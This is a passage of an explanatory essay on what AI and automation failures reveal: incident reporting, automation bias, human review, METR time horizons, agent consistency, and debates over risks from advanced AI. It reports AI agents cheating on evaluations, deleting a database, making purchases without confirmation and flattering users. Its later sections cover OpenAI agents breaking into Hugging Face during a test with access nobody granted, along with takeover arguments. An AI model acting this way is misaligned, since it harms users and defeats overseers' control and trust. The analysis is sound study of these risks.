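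The European rules would add the most information about causes, because they require companies to investigate serious incidents, and they would cover many ordinary uses of AI. California's and New York's rules could reveal dangerous events inside AI companies that no journalist knows about, but only the gravest ones. Rules like aviation's would add reports of near misses. None of the AI laws would make it possible to calculate a failure rate without data on how much the systems are used, which NHTSA's Standing General Order also lacks.

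If companies had to report every wrong answer from a chatbot, officials could not read all the reports, let alone investigate them. Requiring companies to report a short list of dangerous events, whether or not they cause harm, would be more useful than requiring them to report everything.

### When small accidents predict large ones

Even a complete record of small failures would not show how likely a disaster is. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers, proposed a ratio between minor and major accidents in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers later drew this as a triangle, with minor accidents at the base and major ones at the tip. Many concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

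Fred Manuele, a safety engineer and one of Heinrich's best-known critics, pointed out that nobody could check the ratio because Heinrich's original data had disappeared. He also cited American insurance figures in which small claims for workplace injuries had fallen much faster than large ones. If the triangle had a fixed shape, both should have fallen at the same rate. The idea does have some support, though. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that those with more of the less serious injuries were more likely to have a death.

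Both findings make sense if a workplace has several kinds of hazard. Imagine a plant where, over ten years, slips cause 1,000 minor injuries and one death, while overfilled tanks cause two minor injuries and one explosion that kills 15 people. If managers prevent 90 per cent of the slips, minor injuries fall by about 90 per cent, from 1,002 to 102, but expected deaths fall by only about 6 per cent, from 16 to 15.1. Minor injuries may still help to identify badly run sites, because a company that neglects its floors may also neglect its tanks, though it can fix the floors without making the tanks safer.

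On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level going down. Liquid poured out of a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had a low rate of personal injuries and that managers had relied on this rate as a sign of safety. Years of cost-cutting had left the plant in worse condition.

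Other small events at the refinery did predict the explosion. There had been eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack in earlier years, and the liquid had risen too high during most start-ups of the unit. The Chemical Safety Board found that neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, had investigated them. The releases hurt nobody, so they did not appear in the injury rate.

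Small events predict large ones when both share a mechanism. We can test for this by asking what else would have had to happen for the small event to become a disaster. When a Waymo drives at speed into a closed freeway lane, a worker standing there may be all it would have taken, but no small change would turn a scraped bollard in a car park into a fatal high-speed crash. Similarly, an agent that deletes a test database because its account has too many permissions could delete a hospital's records for the same reason, while a chatbot inventing a quotation for a lawyer is very little evidence of that danger.

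To apply this test across a whole database, researchers would need to group entries by cause. Many existing categories are types of harm, such as financial loss or injury, which can separate events with the same cause or group otherwise unrelated ones. The same kind of permissions error might lose one company money and stop another's ambulances, and the two cases would appear under different headings.

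## Experiments on human supervision and on the consistency of AI models

Experiments can help show whether automation makes people worse at noticing problems. If researchers give an automated aid to a randomly chosen half of a group, and that half notices fewer problems than the other half, the aid is probably the reason. Crash records seldom allow such a conclusion, because people who use automation differ in many other ways from people who don't. Researchers also can't rerun the Tempe crash with a second operator in the car, or with software that failed often enough to keep the operator alert.

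The drawback of these experiments is that the tasks are artificial. Volunteers in a simulator know that nobody will get hurt and that researchers are watching them. Researchers also have to make the machine fail often enough to collect data. Frequent failures should keep people alert, so experiments may understate how inattentive people become when supervising a machine that almost never fails.

### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

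Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared the errors student volunteers made in a basic flight simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and half of the 80 volunteers had its help.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that the half of the volunteers who had a computer aid had a much lower response rate than the half who relied only on their instruments. The aided volunteers had instruments too, so they could have done just as well by ignoring the computer, but its presence changed what they looked at.

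Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of omission, in which people miss problems that the automation failed to flag, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced their errors of commission but not their errors of omission. This is likely because trained people can check the advice they are given, but nothing prompts them to check when an alarm fails to sound.

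In the same experiment, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to make either kind of error. This is a reason to doubt that the second crew member whom Uber had removed before the Tempe crash would have noticed the danger, although a colleague in the next seat might have discouraged the operator from watching television.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. When the researchers looked back through the results, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But that feeling was not randomly assigned, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

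Pilots in this study also tended to remember seeing warning signs that had not been there. An investigator relying only on an interview might therefore conclude that the cockpit had displayed a false warning. In Tempe, the NTSB could check what happened against the car's own data.

### Taking back the wheel

Drivers of partly automated cars sometimes have to take over at short notice. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long this takes. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing another visual task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over once during the experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

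Alerts seem to help drivers take back control from automated cars much faster. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that an alert shortens take-over time by 64.7 per cent and that a head-up display, which shows information in the driver's line of sight, shortens it by 14.8 per cent.

Alerts help less in the accidents that investigators see most often, because a car that has misjudged the road usually doesn't detect its error. In Tempe the alarm came too late for any driver to do anything useful. Results from experiments in which the car alerts the driver to take over apply best to Level 3 systems, which are designed to give such alerts. These results probably overstate how well drivers take over from Level 2 systems, because those drivers often have to notice the problem themselves.

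The benefit of recent practice fits Bainbridge's argument that people who rarely have to intervene will do it badly. But participants in these studies practiced during the same session, and a driver whose car last needed help eight months ago has had no comparable practice.

Average takeover times can also mislead designers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some drivers take much longer than the mean and that collisions happen among these outliers. As an invented example, suppose drivers need three seconds on average, but one in 50 needs eight. If cars give seven seconds' warning, a fleet with 1,000 handovers a day would have 20 late ones, even though the warning is more than twice the average takeover time. Martens and Zhang add that they measured how quickly people took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

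### When a person and an AI decide together

Many companies describe human review of an AI system's work as a safeguard, assuming that the person and the system together will do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this assumption by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a result from the 50th percentile to about the 41st.

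That is a demanding comparison, because a pair can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. In an invented example, an AI gets 90 cases out of 100 right, and a reviewer who can overrule it corrects five of its ten errors. The pair's score then depends on how often the reviewer wrongly overrules correct answers. If this happens eight times, the pair gets 87 right, and if it happens only twice, the pair gets 93 right.

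The average also hides some successes. According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI did best in tasks where people outperformed the AI working alone, and in tasks that involved creating content. The first result makes sense, since someone better than the AI at a task is probably also better at judging when to overrule it. It also suggests that human review will become less useful as models overtake their reviewers, unless the reviewers get help.

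Companies may still have reason to keep a human reviewer when the AI is more accurate. The experiments mostly measure average performance, and a hospital might accept a few more small mistakes from a doctor who reliably stops the AI from giving a fatal dose. But the hospital would have to test whether the doctor does stop it, because automation bias is a reason to doubt that.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, before many people had AI agents to supervise. In a later annotation experiment, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Making an AI's suggestions as easy to reject as to accept may therefore be a simple improvement. Many programs currently give users a single button to accept a suggestion but an empty box to fill in if they disagree.

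Checking a coding agent's work is harder than checking an annotation, because a program can pass its tests and still be unsuitable for use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. A careful reviewer can therefore catch problems that the tests miss, though this finding does not show how many a hurried reviewer would catch.

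METR's staff also have to check agents' work, because some agents cheat on its tests. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, staff look for more by hand, and several people then review everything flagged. This partly addresses the omission problem, because the reviewers are told where to look, but they can still miss cheating that neither the software nor their colleagues noticed.

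### Whether doctors lose their skill

Medicine has some of the best evidence on what happens when experts work with AI and then have to do without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video, and the doctor decides what to do about them.

The software generally helps while it is switched on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with over 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they did not. But when Zhou's own hospital tried such a system for three months, doctors found adenomas in 40.1 per cent of patients with it and 41.8 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

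In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how well doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI after they had begun using it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

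The study was observational, so the fall may have had another cause. The patients in the two periods differed in sex and in how many had sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remained. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not decline, but these are rare enough that a small decline would be hard to detect.

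Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have started looking at less of the screen rather than forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They had an average of 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a fifth of their ability. Zhou mentions another study in which people's eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was marking the video. If doctors kept that habit when the AI was off, they would miss more adenomas, but the habit might be easier to correct than a lost skill.

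Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
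|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it, and they did no worse afterwards than they had at the start. But they were gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. In the last phase, three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies, instead of the planned minimum of 100 each.

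The experienced doctors in the Norwegian study are the better comparison with the Polish study. Their odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times what they had been before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so a fall of about two to five percentage points would be compatible with both studies, although they did not measure quite the same thing. The Norwegian results are evidence against a loss as large as the Polish study suggested, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

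Other researchers have found little sign of lost skill so far. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the results a reassuring signal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. All these doctors still made the decisions themselves, so they kept in practice.

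### Ninety-nine per cent, a hundred times

When people can't check every step, more depends on how reliably the AI works by itself. An average success rate is a poor guide to this, because small risks accumulate over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For 100 steps that each succeed 99 per cent of the time, that is

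0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37 per cent.

To complete such a task 99 per cent of the time, an agent would need to get each step right 99.99 per cent of the time. The calculation is a useful warning against judging an agent by a short demonstration, but it assumes, often wrongly, that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them.

An agent that runs its program and sees an error message can try again. If it makes a mistake on one step in 100 but notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. But an agent can't repair a mistake it hasn't noticed, and some mistakes are permanent, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

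Mistakes also tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands a request at the start may get every later step wrong. In an extreme case, one task in 100 goes wrong at every step and the other 99 go perfectly, so steps and tasks both succeed 99 per cent of the time. If mistakes were independent, the same accuracy per step would mean that only 37 per cent of 100-step tasks succeed.

METR's data on GPT-5 fall between these extremes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin flip, six attempts at the same task would all have succeeded only 1.6 per cent of the time. A second attempt would therefore have been useless for many tasks, but someone who knew which tasks the model always completed could have relied on it for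 those.

### How long a task an agent can complete

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it will succeed four times out of five. The length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes. METR fits the following curve to each agent's results:

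p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The table gives both horizons for several models, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
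|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |

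A company that read only the first column might give Claude Opus 4.6 a day's work and expect a usable result, but it would get one about half the time. To get four successes out of five, it would have to limit tasks to about an hour.

For many jobs, even an 80 per cent success rate is far too low. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more short tasks and the result would depend heavily on how METR analysed them. For example, extending the fitted curves would give a 99 per cent horizon of about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6 and more than three minutes for Mythos Preview, but this tenfold difference comes mostly from the shape of the curves.

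The published figures are uncertain too. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, including the 50 per cent figure for Mythos Preview. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed at very easy tasks, which flattened its curve. When METR recalculated the curve as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, but its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better.

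The table therefore does not show that Opus 4.6 is unusually erratic. Its 50 per cent horizon is ten times its 80 per cent one, compared with about four times for Gemini, but much of that difference may be noise. METR predicted results on unfamiliar tasks best when it gave every model the same β, which would make the ratio the same for all of them.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. However, the human experts knew less about each task than an employee would know about their own job, so the listed times are probably longer than someone familiar with the work would need.

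### The same task five times

Time horizons combine results from many tasks, so they don't show whether an agent would do the same thing twice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 customer service tasks for a simulated airline.

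Researchers measured consistency by taking the share of successful attempts at each task, p, and calculating (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one that approves the same refund three times out of five scores 0.04. Two agents can therefore both be right 60 per cent of the time and have very different scores. If one always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100, an employer can give it those and keep the rest for people. An agent with a 60 per cent chance at every task will complete any one of them five times in a row only 8 per cent of the time.

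Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models, including the newest. Accuracy had improved much more than their overall measure of reliability, which rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words where they could, but results still varied. They give rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers as possible reasons.

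Models also coped better with broken tools than with reworded requests. Many did noticeably worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. When the researchers made tools fail at random with 20 per cent probability, for example by returning an error or not responding, most models lost little accuracy. This is good evidence that agents can repair some problems during a task. But a broken tool usually fails obviously, as Bainbridge wanted machines to do, whereas an agent that has misunderstood "Friday AM" gets no error message.

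The most useful improvement for a human reviewer would be a model whose confidence indicated which of its results were likely to be wrong. A reviewer with time to check only a tenth of an agent's work could then decide which tenth to check. The models' confidence had come to match their average success rate more closely, but a model that reports 80 per cent confidence on every task, and succeeds on 80 per cent of them, still gives the reviewer no way to choose. On the general tasks, newer models were no better than older ones at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some were worse.

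These findings seem to conflict with METR's, in which the 80 per cent horizon nearly quadrupled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. But METR's measure rises whenever an agent becomes more accurate, while Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate reliability from accuracy. An agent can become much more dependable at half-hour tasks while remaining erratic at the hardest tasks it can sometimes do. If companies keep giving their agents harder work, customers may see little improvement in reliability.

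One objection is that reliability will follow from accuracy, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in principle but reply that current models are far from perfect. Their study is also limited because it used only two sets of tasks, with one version of the surrounding software for each, and relied on a language model to judge whether agents had broken the rules.

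The paper cites real failures as motivation, including the database that Replit's agent deleted, a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation, and illegal advice that a New York City chatbot gave to businesses. These examples are weaker evidence of inconsistency than the paper suggests, because a single event can't show whether a system is inconsistent. If the New York chatbot gave everyone the same illegal advice, it was consistent. Waymo's school-bus fault was dangerous partly because it was consistent across thousands of cars.

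The experiments provide the weakest evidence about rare disasters. Five attempts at each of 26 customer-service tasks make 130 attempts. If an agent did nothing seriously wrong in any of them, the formula that RAND used for driverless cars would still give a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 2.3 per cent for the failure rate. At that rate, a company with 1,000 customers a day could have 23 serious failures daily. Even this calculation overstates what the test shows, because five attempts at the same task provide less information than one attempt at each of five different tasks, and the request that eventually goes wrong may not resemble any of the 26.

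## What field failures imply about risks from more advanced AI

People who know the record of AI failures well disagree about what it implies. Some expect today's accidents to recur on a larger scale as the stakes rise, while others see a technology with ordinary faults that institutions can manage. A third group thinks software this brittle cannot outwit anybody, and that fear of superintelligence distracts from the harm the software already does. Some of the people most worried about advanced AI think clumsy failures reveal little about it, because only weak systems are clumsy. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company during a test, has not resolved the disagreement.

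### Small accidents before large ones

Arnold and Toner (2021) argue in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that small accidents foreshadow large ones. They sort failures into three kinds. In a failure of robustness, unfamiliar input makes a system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something slightly different from what its designers wanted. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system. Arnold and Toner expect severe accidents to be more likely under competitive pressure, in complex systems whose parts depend on each other in opaque ways, and where machines act too fast for people to intervene. Untrained or distracted users add to the risk, as does running many copies of the same model.

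None of these conditions goes away when the software improves. A company that rushes out a chatbot to beat a rival has the same reason to rush out a system that runs a power grid. Arnold and Toner also doubted that better systems would quickly replace flawed ones, since airlines and stock exchanges still rely on COBOL, a programming language from 1960. As more people use a system in more places, even its rarest malfunctions will eventually happen.

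Arnold and Toner's scenarios are fictional, but one of them resembles a later case. In that scenario, a company updates its driverless taxis to slow down when they see a face near the windscreen. City buses then carry adverts with a singer's face on them, the taxis brake whenever they come near a bus, and thousands of collisions follow. In August 2025, a Waymo software release also put a new fault into a whole fleet at once, and its cars began to pass stopped school buses. Arnold and Toner were right about the mechanism, but the real fault did far less damage, with no collisions known to Waymo.

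Nageswaran's *AI does not know what it doesn't know* extends Perrow's theory to networks of AI agents, which he considers both complex and tightly coupled. He describes an experiment in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and permission to run commands. They documented 11 successes, including cases where agents disclosed medical records and wiped email servers. In several cases the cause was an interaction that no single design decision explained.

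*The fix isn't hard*, an opinion piece in DT Next by someone who spent four years working on safety at OpenAI, is mainly about weak oversight. The writer says that OpenAI failed to respond adequately to three separate alarms about its agents, and that Anthropic and Meta did not notice their own agents' break-ins until OpenAI's became public. The writer now runs a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, and so has an incentive to find fault with them. But if the account is right, three large companies supervised some of their most capable systems poorly.

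One objection is that people become more careful as the stakes rise. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, new rules halted trading automatically when prices moved too sharply. If dangerous fields adopt AI slowly and learn from small accidents, they may avoid large ones.

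Slow adoption, however, protects people only from systems that become dangerous once they are in use, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any customer had them. Caution in a closely watched industry also didn't stop Waymo from sending its cars back to the freeways before they could handle closed lanes. The only remaining support for the objection is that California took those cars off the freeways before anyone was reported hurt. The argument from small accidents therefore depends heavily on whether regulators keep up with the technology.

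### An ordinary technology that institutions can manage

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mean that it is a tool and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They do not think AI is trivial. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", and they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing.

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep capable AI systems from acquiring power by limiting what the systems can reach and do. Many researchers worry that people will lose control of such systems. They often assume that nobody can stop capable systems from acquiring power, so they try to ensure that powerful systems will have good aims. But engineers already have many ways to limit a system. They can give a program only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, or have it stop automatically when something crosses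 a set threshold. On this view, the Replit agent's deletion of a database is a reason for optimism, because engineers had known the remedy for decades.

Failures are also useful because they weed out bad products. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job. They think the market weeds out careless companies too. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in driverless cars, whereas Uber sold its self-driving unit and General Motors gave up on Cruise's taxis, and they believe safety was part of the reason. Cruise is good evidence for this, since its business collapsed after regulators suspended its permits. But these are only a few companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admitted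 that they did not yet know how much Tesla's attitude to safety would hurt it. Tesla was still running driverless taxis in October 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions and causes a disaster, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, because further observation is unlikely to reveal whether one will happen. They also say their optimism could prove wrong if, for example, competition is unusually intense, or a single company becomes so large that its accident would do enormous damage before the market could punish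 it.

The events of 2026 exposed a gap in this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected tests to reveal dangerous behaviour before a system had access to anything important. At OpenAI, the harm occurred during a test, because the agents obtained access that nobody had given them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in one field, such as cybersecurity, while remaining weak in others.

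They write that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents is not a solved problem. They also think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* draws a similar conclusion from the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 computers in 1988, roughly a tenth of the internet. In its account, the accident was a warning that did relatively little harm and helped people prepare for deliberate attacks.

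The evidence about hiding is skewed, though, because the public knows only about the agents that somebody caught, and those will tend to be the ones that hid badly. Companies keep logs of what their agents do, which makes a perfectly concealed break-in unlikely, but logs help only if someone reads them. If Anthropic and Meta learned of their own incidents only when they went back to look, as the former OpenAI employee says, then the agents did not need to hide well to go unnoticed at the time.

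*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it is not a reason to think the essay is wrong. A better objection is that AI's effects could arrive gradually even if AI does not resemble earlier technologies, and gradual change can still lead to something new. For example, an AI system can take part in a test of its own safety, which electricity could not. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that gradual change gives people time to notice such differences and respond, though this helps only if people use the time.

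### Systems too brittle to outsmart anyone

In the 2023 IEEE Spectrum article that set out her five lessons, former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings argued that self-driving software and ChatGPT work on the same principles, because each makes a statistical guess about the next word or steering movement without understanding the situation. She therefore dismissed "Chicken Littles who claim machines have achieved the ability to outsmart humans". But she thought brittle AI could do harm, and linked automation in American cars to at least 25 deaths. She opposed a ban or a pause and wanted regulators to limit where such systems may operate.

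In its strongest form, the argument is that an AI taking control from people would have to cope for a long time with situations it wasn't trained for, which is exactly where today's systems fail. On this view, a car that forgets a police officer's signal when traffic hides him endangers the people at that junction but gives no reason to expect software that could defeat a government. Another part of the argument is that few officials understand AI well enough to regulate it, and working on superintelligence leaves them less time for cars.

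Several writers made similar arguments about the 2026 break-ins. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compared them to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blamed the model builders' poor controls. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) called the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides other important issues. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, add that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions risk giving the company a defence. Air Canada tried a similar defence in 2024, arguing that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

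This argument doesn't hold because a brittle system can still be dangerous in the way people fear, as Fowler's comparison shows. A virus understands nothing and can still escape from a laboratory. OpenAI's agents made plenty of mistakes, including about how the test was scored, and still got into Hugging Face. Cummings also wrote when language models could do little except produce text. Her contrast between a chatbot that "may give you nonsense" and a car that can kill is weaker now that agents turn text into commands.

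Defenders of her position can drop the claim about brittleness and keep the rest. Companies made the decisions that led to these break-ins, and regulators can hold them responsible without settling whether a model understands anything. This is a good reply, but it moves her position close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

### Cummings's five lessons since 2023

In *Deploying AI*, slides hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Cummings presents her lessons as applying well beyond cars, to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". Three years of further failures make it possible to check them.

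Cummings's first lesson is that automation replaces human errors in driving with human errors in coding. She objected to the popular statistic that drivers cause 94 per cent of accidents, since NHTSA had said only that a driver's error was the last event in the chain leading to a crash. Coding errors, she argued, lie hidden from the start and are harder to deal with. Waymo's school-bus fault fits this description closely, as do its repeated attempts to keep cars out of closed lanes. But Cummings also used the lesson to cast doubt on the claim that automated cars would be safer, and the evidence has gone against her on that point. Although errors did move from drivers to programmers, Waymo's cars have about 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets.

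Cummings's second lesson, that AI's failure modes are hard to predict, has held up better than her example, phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason and the car behind may hit it. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. Cummings then wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have "roughly twice the rate of rear-end collisions" of cars driven by people.

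Waymo's cars now have rear-end crashes with injuries at about half the human rate. Jang also found no sign in the crash reports that sudden braking caused such crashes.

Cummings did not explain in the essay how she arrived at her figure, but she may have compared reported crashes. Until 2025 companies had to report almost any contact, whereas about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, so a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would appear to crash twice as often. Or she may have compared the share of crashes that are rear-end collisions. These make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes and would make up 17 per cent of human drivers', mainly because Waymo's cars avoid so many of the other kinds. Her claim may also have been true of some fleets in 2023, which included Cruise's, but it can't support a general lesson about AI today.

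Cummings's third lesson is that probabilistic estimates are no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. Her cases included Cruise cars that drove through firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines, and Waymo's failures on flooded roads and in closed lanes are similar. The weakness is real, but it is a matter of degree and some of it has shrunk, so Cummings overstated it when she wrote that the models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information" or tell whether their estimates are good enough. In Austin, a Waymo car did stop for a school bus and ask for help, and the person who answered was wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that language models' confidence had come to match their average success rate, though it remained a poor guide to which particular answers were wrong.

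The fourth lesson is that AI needs constant maintenance. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated the position of the rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct lidar readings. Cummings concluded that developers must keep updating their models as the world changes. Updates can also cause failures, a risk she did not mention. One update caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, another made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a third cut OpenAI's servers off from their network. Frequent updates keep a model from becoming outdated but give the company more chances to break something.

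Later events have supported her fifth lesson, about effects on the wider system, better than her others. Her examples were stopped cars that blocked ambulances and a group of 20 Cruise cars that lost their connection at the same time. Since then, a power cut has stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco, and Claude and Grok have failed within minutes of each other, probably because they shared a data centre.

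The lessons about hidden errors, surprises, maintenance and wider systems have lasted, and they are mostly about software and organisations. The argument that AI is too brittle to fear depends on claims about what AI cannot do, and those claims have aged badly.

### When only weak systems fail clumsily

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that superintelligent AI built by current methods would kill everyone, but they do not rest their case on accidents. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI that could defeat humanity would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down in time. They conclude that any clear disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and will not show what a strong one would do.

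They also reject the idea that danger grows in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet, they write, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. AI systems may show no unmistakably alarming behaviour while they are still too weak to be dangerous.

They also argue that even a long list of repaired failures is not evidence that anyone has learned to build safe AI. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to work out the probable cause, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. By contrast, they say, when a language model misbehaves, the developer retrains it until the bad behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

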